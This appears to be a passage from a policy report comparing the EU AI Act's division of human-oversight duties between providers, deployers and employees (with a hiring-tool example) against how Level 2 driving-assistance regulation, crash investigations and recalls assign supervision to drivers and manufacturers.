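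Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they start using a system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would need one for the hiring tool, but a bakery chain would not. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, and the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This is the closest the Act comes to an advance check on a deployer's staffing plans, though the deployer is notifying the authority rather than getting its approval. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January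 2027.

### The causes of automation bias and the duties to address them

The employer controls how many recruiters it has, how many applications each one handles, how long they may take and whether they can overrule the ranking without asking. It cannot change the screen, how fast the tool produces results, the explanations that come with each score or the kinds of mistake the tool tends to make.

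Extra review time can make up for some design flaws. If the tool shows a score with no explanation, a recruiter with ten minutes can read the original CV and form an independent view. Extra time helps much less if the tool slightly undervalues everyone who took a career break, because each score may look reasonable on its own.

Laux and Ruschemeier compare this division of control with the Act's division of duties, using automation bias as the test case. Psychologists have linked the bias to many factors, from tiredness to screen layout. The provider controls only some of these factors, yet Article 14 expressly requires only the provider to enable awareness of the bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias, although the deployer's staff are the ones who over-rely on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the tradition of European product safety law, which focuses on the product's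 supplier.

The table shows the causes they list. They assign the system's design, interface and instructions to the provider, and workload, work environment, bias training and staff selection to the deployer. The other entries extend their reasoning to the remaining causes.

| Cause of automation bias | Who controls it | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Interface design | Provider | Provider, expressly (Article 14) |
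| Information shown to the overseer | Mainly the provider | Provider, expressly (Articles 13 and 14) |
| Complexity of the task | Provider through design; deployer by dividing up the work | Provider under Article 14; deployer by interpretation of Article 26(2) |
| Training | Deployer, using the provider's information | Deployer, expressly (Article 26(2)), but with no mention of automation bias |
| Workload | Deployer | Deployer, by interpretation of "necessary support" |
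| Work environment and social pressure | Deployer | Deployer, by interpretation of "necessary support" |
| Accountability for outcomes | Deployer | No express duty |
| Tiredness | Deployer through shifts and breaks; partly the overseer | Deployer, by interpretation, and under working-time law |
| Conscientiousness and other traits | Deployer, only through selection | Deployer, by interpretation of "necessary competence" |

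Laux and Ruschemeier would close much of this gap by interpretation. They argue that because the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should include what people need to resist it. Deployers would then have a duty to enable awareness of automation bias wherever they control one of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading possible and plausible, which seems about right.

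Some of the best measures against over-reliance do not raise awareness of it. For example, halving a recruiter's caseload may reduce over-reliance without teaching the recruiter anything about it. A duty limited to raising awareness would not cover this measure, even though the deployer could adopt it immediately. "Necessary support" is a better legal basis because it does not depend on the recruiter's awareness.

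The finding is limited because Laux and Ruschemeier assume that causes established in general research on automation also apply to the oversight of AI, and they do not rank the causes. If screen design mattered far more than workload, concentrating on providers would be less of a mistake. There is also a case for putting the express duty on the provider, which can fix a screen once for thousands of employers, although it cannot fix a recruiter's workload.

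### When the deployer finds the task impossible

Suppose the employer reviews 20 shortlisted and 20 low-ranked applications for each of its 50 monthly vacancies, at ten minutes each. Those 2,000 applications take about 333 hours a month, slightly more than two full-time recruiters can work. One recruiter working 160 hours a month would have less than five minutes for each application, even with no other duties.

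One person cannot do this task, but the employer can make it possible by hiring another recruiter, reassigning one, or using the tool for fewer vacancies. Reviewing fewer applications is cheaper, but it makes patterns of error harder to see and may breach the provider's instructions if they specify the sample. As long as the employer has such options, it will struggle to blame the design.

If two well-trained recruiters with plenty of time still cannot tell good scores from bad ones, reorganising the work will not help. The employer then needs the provider to change the product, but the Act does not entitle deployers to a better screen, a slower workflow or fuller explanations. Article 13 requires the provider to supply adequate instructions, but the Act gives the employer no procedure for enforcing this itself.

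A detailed report from the employer, with examples and override rates, can trigger duties that the provider owes to the authorities. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes together with the deployer that reported it. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may also complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority will not necessarily order a redesign.

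Beyond that, the employer depends on its contract. It could ask for a warranty that a recruiter can properly review a stated number of applications per day, a right to end the contract if that proves false, and a pause in fees while use of the tool is suspended. A large bank may get these terms, but a small firm that signs up online almost certainly won't, and may have to keep paying for a tool that the law forbids it to use.

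The employer is in the strongest position before it buys. It can run a trial in which its own recruiters use the tool on old applications, some with deliberately wrong scores, and see how many of the errors they catch. It can then decline to buy without legal justification. Later, it may be required to suspend the tool when recruiters have got used to it and nobody remembers how the old process worked.

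### What the Act asks of the overseer

The recruiter appears in Articles 14 and 26 only as a person to whom the employer assigns oversight. The Act calls the parties with duties under it "operators", a term that covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. An employee who oversees a system is none of these. People who work alone are the exception. For example, a self-employed radiologist who buys a scan reader for a private practice is both deployer and overseer, and has all the duties in Article 26.

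Employees' duties come from other law, which varies by country and profession. Employment contracts generally require people to follow reasonable instructions and take reasonable care. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work adds modest duties. Workers must, as far as possible, take care of their own safety and that of others affected by their work, in accordance with their training and their employer's instructions. They must also report serious and immediate dangers to the employer. These duties do not reduce the employer's own responsibility.

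The Act uses the same words for a radiologist and a recruiter who oversee AI, but the radiologist has much heavier duties and faces very different personal consequences for failing at the task. Medical regulators and courts expect a doctor to exercise independent judgement to the standard of a competent colleague, whatever the software suggests. A doctor who signs off on scans without looking at them could face disciplinary proceedings, and in some circumstances doctors may have a professional duty to refuse unsafe work. In most countries, recruiters have no licensing body or comparable code.

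The Act does not prevent an employer from writing "ensures that all AI rankings are accurate and fair" into the recruiter's job description. The employer would still be responsible to the authorities for assigning a properly supported person, but the clause could give a manager grounds to discipline the recruiter for a mistake that nobody could have caught.

Article 87 gives the overseer some protection by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. An employer may not retaliate against a recruiter who properly reports that the company's oversight is a sham. But the Act does not give the recruiter a right to stop using the tool or to insist on a smaller caseload.

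### How a deployer becomes a provider

An employer dissatisfied with the tool might alter it, but this is legally risky because Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online text with the July 2026 amendments, lists three ways this can happen.

The simplest way for a deployer to become a provider is to rebrand the system. If a retail group puts its own name on the hiring tool and rolls it out as "StaffFinder", it becomes the provider even if it hasn't changed the code. The provision doesn't override contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so the original company might agree to keep doing the compliance work.

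A deployer also becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the tool on the employer's past hires could easily qualify. Replacing the review screen with one built by the employer's own programmers might also qualify, since the screen is part of what lets people oversee the tool. The definition does not clearly exempt changes that improve compliance, so an employer that repairs a provider's bad oversight design may become responsible for the whole system.

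The third route is to give the system a new purpose. For example, an employer might rank 400 CVs with a general-purpose chatbot that its maker never offered for hiring. Schnurr (2026) writes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably count as changing its intended purpose. The employer would then be the provider of a high-risk hiring tool and would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Many employers that do this will not know they have taken on these duties.

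Whether the employer remains a deployer depends partly on the chatbot's maker. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) interprets the Commission's draft classification guidelines to mean that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A maker that has not excluded those uses is probably already the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer remains a deployer.

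When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for the specific system but must help its successor. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An ordinary deployer is not entitled to this help. For example, an employer that wants to know why its recruiters cannot spot the tool's errors gets only the instructions for use, unless it modifies the tool enough to become the provider.

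However, an original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot maker that consistently excludes hiring can therefore stay out of the high-risk category and refuse to hand over any documentation. The employer would then have to show that recruiters can effectively oversee a system whose workings it cannot inspect. In practice, the employer will usually have to stop using the chatbot for hiring.

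Article 25(3) has a separate rule for AI safety components of products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts. The product's manufacturer counts as the provider of the AI component if the component is sold with the product, or put into service later, under the manufacturer's name.

### The supplier behind the provider

A hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model involves three parties: the model's developer, the tool's provider and the employer that deploys it. The developer may know why the model misreads certain CVs, the provider knows how the tool turns the model's output into a score, and the employer knows who applies. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this uneven knowledge and point out that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular use. Some of the oversight work therefore has to happen after deployment.

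Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies. Suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

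The employer is not a party to this agreement. If the developer updates the model, the hiring tool may start to score applicants differently, although neither the employer nor the recruiter has changed anything. Whether they hear about the update depends on what the developer agreed to tell the toolmaker and what the toolmaker passes on. Without a warning, the recruiter could be relying on outdated knowledge of the tool's typical errors.

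Schnurr describes even longer chains, in which providers reach a model through a cloud company and have no direct contract with its developer, or systems call on web services whose operators may not know they are supplying a high-risk system. He also warns that suppliers may keep their products out of high-risk uses if the duty to share information seems uncertain or excessive, though he gives no example of this happening. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would have to share such information, but the concern is reasonable in areas such as medicine, where losing a good model could hurt patients.

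The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported in December 2025 that the Commission also planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. The Commission's own list included separate guidelines on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, described both as still in development in June. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, as *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains. By early December 2026 the value-chain and modification guidelines did not seem to have appeared even in draft, so an employer that wants to rebuild a bad review screen has no official guidance on whether this would make it the provider.

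## How Level 2 driving divides the same work

An employer that dislikes its hiring tool's review screen can ask for a better one or stop using the tool. The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise it alone, in the way the manufacturer designed. Under the industry's own standard, supervision is the driver's job. Regulators in Europe and the United States have had to address separately whether drivers can do it.

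### What the SAE standard assigns to the driver

SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation. It divides driving into subtasks, including steering, controlling speed, and "object and event detection and response", which means noticing hazards and reacting to them. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, and it may respond to some hazards, but the driver has to deal with any that it misses.

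The driver has to watch for every hazard because they cannot tell in advance which ones the system will miss. Even if it brakes correctly for 99 stopped cars out of 100, the driver has to watch for all 100.

Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide that reproduces the standard's table of roles, lists the driver's other tasks. The driver decides when to switch the system on or off, intervenes when safety requires it, and immediately takes over all the driving when necessary.

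J3016 defines a role by what the design expects of a person, whether or not they do it. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. This is sensible, since a car's level should not change every time its driver looks at a phone. But it makes the label "Level 2" no evidence that anyone can supervise the car. A car whose steering errors left the driver half a second to react would still be Level 2.

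The standard is voluntary, and SAE International says it imposes no requirements on driving systems. It has no equivalent of the requirement of effective oversight in Article 14(1) of the AI Act. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that the key to safety at this level is making sure the supervisor can intervene effectively. He adds that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless cars, and that this blurring leads some drivers to underestimate how closely they need to watch.

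### The manufacturer's design choices

Two crashes in early 2024 show how much the driver's task depends on design. Both cars were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. One hit a stationary vehicle on a highway in San Antonio, and the other hit two in Philadelphia. Both were travelling at more than 115 kilometres an hour, and the crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

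Driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check whether the driver is paying attention, has improved since the first Level 2 cars. Early systems only measured whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Ford's camera checks attention much more directly by following the driver's eyes, and the system gives an alert when the driver looks away for five continuous seconds.

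In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, each for no more than 0.4 seconds, and each glance restarted the five-second timer. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the road, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position, the system consistently mistook looking at the phone for looking through the windscreen.

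Better monitoring is possible. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, awards its top ratings only to cars that also detect repeated short glances away from the road, including glances that total ten seconds within any 30. A driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system meeting this test should have warned him about his repeated glances.

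Another warning may not have prevented the crashes. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before. A lockout, which stops an inattentive driver from using the system for a while, is harder to ignore. But Ford sells hands-free BlueCruise by subscription, so it has a commercial reason not to lock drivers out too readily.

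The manufacturer also chooses the system's operational design domain, the roads and conditions it is designed for. Ford's BlueCruise software allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. The NTSB praises this restriction because it doesn't rely on drivers to follow the manual. But BlueCruise's second mode, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 miles (182 kilometres) an hour.

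Even on an approved highway, conditions can make supervision harder. In the Philadelphia crash, the car was going about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver would have had a clear view of the stopped cars for nearly eight seconds at 45 mph, compared with less than five at 72 mph. Ford's software could detect speed limits and adjust the car's speed, but drivers did not have to use this feature with BlueCruise, and could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

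The instructions were also incomplete. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for stationary vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, partly to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this major gap, although it contained general warnings and an instruction to watch the road at all times.

How smoothly a driver can take back control also matters. Drivers may hesitate to make small corrections if nudging the wheel switches the system off. BlueCruise lets the driver steer within the lane without switching it off. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that sharing the steering this way keeps drivers more engaged, even though the car holds the centre of its lane less precisely. A manufacturer that aims for the smoothest possible steering may therefore have less attentive drivers.

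Easy overrides are also risky, because the driver may be the one making the mistake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside.

Neither BlueCruise crash clearly shows that supervision was infeasible. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to see the hazard and react. It estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit. She faces charges of homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date. The San Antonio driver was sober and knew his car, so his crash is better evidence that an ordinary driver can drift into inattention. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both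 crashes. It said contributing factors included the car's inability to detect the stationary vehicle in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires before sale

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers "driver control assistance systems", which it equates with SAE Level 2. It entered into force in September 2024. To get approval under it, a manufacturer must satisfy a national authority through documents, track tests and drives on public roads. By contrast, the provider of a hiring tool can check its own compliance with Article 14.

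Regulation 171 does not apply to every Level 2 car, because some simpler systems that combine steering and speed control can still get approval under an older steering regulation.

The regulation leaves responsibility for driving entirely with the driver, but makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping the driver engaged. The manufacturer must take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse, prevent over-reliance, and avoid marketing that misleads customers about what the system can do. It must also design the system so that its actions remain controllable, allowing for the time a driver might need to react.

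This controllability rule comes close to banning supervision that leaves the driver too little time to react. If the car suddenly steers towards a barrier, the driver must be able to correct it safely. The rule fits less well when a system fails to brake, as in the Ford crashes, because it covers "control actions by the system". Another provision may help in such cases, because it requires the manufacturer to explain to the authority why any limit the system cannot detect does not make the system unsafe.

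Unlike Article 14, the regulation sets specific times. Above 10 kilometres an hour, the system must react at the latest as follows:

| What the driver does | What the system must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both hands off the wheel | Ask for hands on the wheel | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Looks away from the road | Ask for eyes on the road | 5 seconds |
| Keeps looking away | Repeat the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration | 3 seconds after the first request |
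| Still does not respond | Tell the driver to take control | 5 seconds after the stronger request |
| Remains disengaged | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 10 seconds after the stronger request |

A driver could therefore look away for 18 seconds before the car has to begin its stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car would travel about 650 metres in that time. These are outer limits, and manufacturers can design their cars to intervene sooner.

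The five-second limit for looking away matches Ford's. A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds, the length of the San Antonio driver's last glance. But the manufacturer must also have a strategy for repeated short glances away from the road, and a system that reset its timer after each one would struggle to meet this requirement.

Manufacturers must also lock a driver out of the assistance system for the rest of the trip after prolonged inattention, at least when the car has begun more than one emergency stop. A driver who always looks up just in time to prevent one would never trigger this required lockout.

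The regulation also requires the system to try to identify the speed limit. Drivers can choose a higher speed themselves, but the system may not let them set a standing margin above the limit. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes to the authority as soon as practical and report at least once a year on how the system performs on the road.

But the regulation relies heavily on the driver in places. It accepts that a system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules, and says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Deeming a driver involved has much the same weakness as defining a role. The introduction also acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but not paying attention.

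Under the 2024 text, the request for hands on the wheel must come within ten seconds, which rules out hands-free driving like BlueCruise. But GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal that would let systems withhold the request on highway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. Systems would then have to rely even more on the camera to keep the driver engaged.

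### Recalls and investigations in the United States

US federal law sets no performance requirements for Level 2 systems or their driver monitoring. The NTSB says the Department of Transportation's automated-vehicle policy covers only Levels 3 to 5. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that also works at night. Cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, but between 62 and about 90 mph the brakes only have to activate.

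The carmakers' trade association has published voluntary principles, Auto Innovators' *Driver Monitoring Principles*, which include making driver monitoring standard on Level 2 cars.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, therefore mostly acts after cars are on the road. It can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall. Since 2021 it has also required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it.

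The Autopilot recall is the most important example of this approach. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that, after discussions with the agency, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023 for every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla's description of the defect was that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

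The recall treated weak protection against misuse as a safety defect in the car. A driver may be at fault for misusing Autopilot, but the manufacturer still has to make misuse harder. Article 14(2) of the AI Act similarly requires oversight to address risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, the update adds checks on drivers who use Autosteer, the steering function, away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly fail to stay attentive eventually lose access to Autosteer. Such an update can change how two million people have to supervise their cars, and none of them has to visit a garage.

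In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reports one concern: drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse that part later. A safeguard against misuse is much weaker if the drivers most likely to misuse the system can turn the safeguard off.

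PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla the following month. The agency had counted at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The crash count is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't show how far the updated cars had driven. The test is stronger evidence because it compares the two versions directly, though only with the camera covered.

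NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had the update by January 2026. NHTSA had apparently not closed the inquiry by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it, and it has not said whether the update works.

Another NHTSA investigation concerns how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, performs in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, an advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The agency had found crashes in which the system did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each crash, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the investigation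 covers 3.2 million cars.

These crashes are closer to cases where supervision was infeasible than the BlueCruise crashes are, but a late alert doesn't prove that it was infeasible, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road with or without an alert. A driver who could see the vehicle ahead despite the sun or fog may have had time to brake. If the driver couldn't see it either, an earlier warning might have been the only thing that could have helped.

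NHTSA also had three BlueCruise investigations pending when Shepardson reported on the NTSB's findings for Reuters in 2026. Courts can also assign blame after a crash, as a Miami jury did in 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### What the NTSB has asked manufacturers to do

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using Level 2 systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. It also asked them to find a better way to detect whether drivers are engaged than measuring force on the steering wheel. The NTSB recorded five of the carmakers' responses to the second request as acceptable and one as unacceptable. Ford did not yet make Level 2 cars and was not among the six, but it later adopted both ideas.

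In 2020, the board recommended that NHTSA and SAE International develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied, and NHTSA later told investigators that SAE had shown a lack of interest. Two SAE committees were examining the subject in 2020, but SAE, whose own standard makes the driver the supervisor, has not helped produce the standards the board wanted for keeping drivers in that role.

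The BlueCruise report contains six new recommendations, none addressed to drivers. The NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time alerts so that drivers look away only briefly. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding according to the system's abilities and the road.

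The board asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2, along with automatic crash notifications to the manufacturer and better data recording. It asked the Department of Transportation for comprehensive design guidelines covering maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers engaged.

The request for better records matters for deciding who should answer for a crash, because the police and the board could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. The board had been asking for standard data on automated driving since 2017. In 2026 it closed three of those older recommendations, judging that they had been handled unacceptably, and replaced them.

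Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson, and NHTSA said it would review them. Even if both accept them in full, the changes would apply only to new vehicles, and drivers of existing vehicles would have the same supervision task as before.

### How a driver differs from an AI overseer

A recruiter can be much better placed than a private driver, because an employer can train the recruiter, share out the work or negotiate changes with the AI provider. Private drivers have no such organisation to help them. UNECE requires manufacturers to offer free information about their systems, but acknowledges that no authority can guarantee drivers will read or understand it.

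However, the employer holds most of these powers. A driver can switch off the car's system at any moment without asking anyone, and Regulation 171 protects this ability. A recruiter who distrusts the hiring tool may have to keep using it until a manager agrees to stop. The recruiter is better off than the driver under a good employer but may be worse off under a bad one, because the employer decides both the workload and whether to use the system.

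A recruiter usually has more time than a driver to work out what is wrong, because the car keeps moving in the meantime. An application can wait until the next day, and any time pressure usually comes from a business decision that the employer can reverse. Stopping a hiring tool is also safer than stopping a car on a motorway.

Errors are much harder to see in hiring than in driving. A driver can see the car drift towards a barrier and usually knows within seconds whether it has recovered. An employer never learns how well a wrongly rejected applicant would have done the job. The people it hires may all perform well, which makes the tool look reliable however many good applicants it has rejected. Radiology is somewhere in between, since a missed bleed may show up on a later scan or when the patient gets worse.

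Seeing how a system performs does not always make drivers more careful. The NTSB points out that drivers learn from experience which situations a system handles well, and may then stop watching in them. A recruiter can come to trust a system in the same way, without the occasional fright that might correct that trust.

A recruiter's attention is also harder to monitor than a driver's. A camera can detect a driver looking at a central screen, but a recruiter is supposed to be looking at one, and eye tracking would reveal little about whether the recruiter had weighed an applicant's experience. Organisations can keep planting wrong scores once the tool is in use, as in a trial before purchase, and correct them before anyone acts on them. Carmakers could not safely test drivers by inserting steering errors in motorway traffic. An employer that regularly planted wrong scores might know more about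 its recruiters' supervision than Ford knew about its drivers', but Article 26 does not expressly require these checks.

Drivers also have a stronger personal reason to pay attention than recruiters do, because a crash could kill them, while a bad score puts a recruiter in no physical danger. That danger did not keep the San Antonio driver's eyes on the road, so an employer should not expect a warning about automation bias to make a recruiter much more attentive.

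A crash brings in the police and insurers, and sometimes federal investigators, but when a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, there is usually no incident to report. The applicant may know that the employer used AI but have no way to tell that the score was wrong. If an audit eventually reveals a pattern, the recruiter may already have approved thousands of rankings with the same error, and the records will list the recruiter as the approver of each one.

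## Whether people can perform the supervision

An auditor who sees a recruiter's name beside thousands of rankings can tell who clicked to approve them, but not whether a capable recruiter could have found the errors. That depends on what people can do with the time, attention and information they have. The best evidence comes from driving, because investigators can often reconstruct a crash to the second.

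### Too little time

At 100 km/h (62 mph), a car covers about 28 metres every second. A driver who takes two seconds to respond to a hazard travels 56 metres before braking, and one who takes five seconds travels 140 metres. With hard braking on a dry road, stopping takes roughly another 56 metres. The driver who responds in two seconds can therefore stop for a stationary vehicle that comes into view 112 metres ahead, or four seconds away, while the one who takes five seconds needs 196 metres, or seven seconds.

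NHTSA investigators examined crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in investigation EA22-002. For 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, they had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The last column of the table applies the braking example to their results.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | What a driver who brakes after two seconds could do at 62 mph |
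|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) | Stop at least 168 metres short |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) | Stop at least 28 metres short |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) | Stop if the hazard was visible for at least four seconds; otherwise hit it at a lower speed |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 (7%) | Hit it before braking |

The real crashes happened at various speeds, and some hazards were moving, so the last column is only an illustration. Still, lack of time explains few of these crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109. Even in the eight fastest cases, NHTSA thought a prompt response might have made the crash less severe.

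Drivers had much less time in another group of 55 crashes. They had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these crashes, the car crashed less than five seconds after the steering switched off. In that time, a driver who believed the car was still steering had to notice the drift, work out the reason and correct it. NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. The systems it tested from other manufacturers paused lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it, so Tesla could have removed much of this problem.

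Drivers can gain some time by slowing down, but they can do little about a sudden steering error that leaves them half a second to react. Only the manufacturer can limit how sharply the system steers or add a safeguard that acts faster than a person. Sometimes it is better not to rely on a human response at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. A person may still be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand.

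### Attention that fades

Most drivers in the frontal crashes NHTSA investigated had time to respond but reacted late or not at all. In the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In one crash, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

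These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's pre-recall attention checks. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 included 211 frontal crashes that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's combination of weak attention checks and a system that encouraged confidence led to foreseeable misuse. It also found that Tesla was an outlier when compared with other manufacturers.

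That comparison suggests a design problem, but a set of crashes cannot show how often drivers stop paying attention, because it leaves out drivers who looked away and got home safely and those who braked in time. NHTSA also acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data made the crash rate uncertain. The finding that an attentive driver would have seen the hazard does not show that ordinary people can stay attentive for a whole journey.

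In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) analysed four sets of recordings from real journeys. Drivers did things other than driving, such as using a phone, more often and for a larger share of the time when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so some of the difference may be because they use it on easier stretches of road.

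*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, describes two month-long field studies. In one, drivers of Volvos with the Pilot Assist system were distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. In the other, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they drove over 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention-related warnings, roughly one every three miles. They took about three seconds on average to respond, usually soon enough to prevent a stronger warning. However, the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that drivers learn to do whatever the car's monitoring system registers as attention, which may have little to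 do with watching the road.

Simulator studies are less consistent. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in urban scenes where a pedestrian or an oncoming car might cross their path. They told the participants that the automation could not detect hazards. When driving manually, most people acted before a potential hazard became real, but with hands-off Level 2 they tended to wait until it had. Some of these events left only two seconds before a collision, so drivers who waited had little time to react.

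Lee and colleagues note that earlier simulator studies had found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. But in one of them, performance deteriorated more under Level 2 over a 40-minute drive. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports signs that drivers in an experiment paid more attention under Level 2. The evidence was a higher mental workload, which could also mean that supervising the car was tiring. People may well supervise carefully during a short session in front of researchers and become less careful after a month of uneventful commuting.

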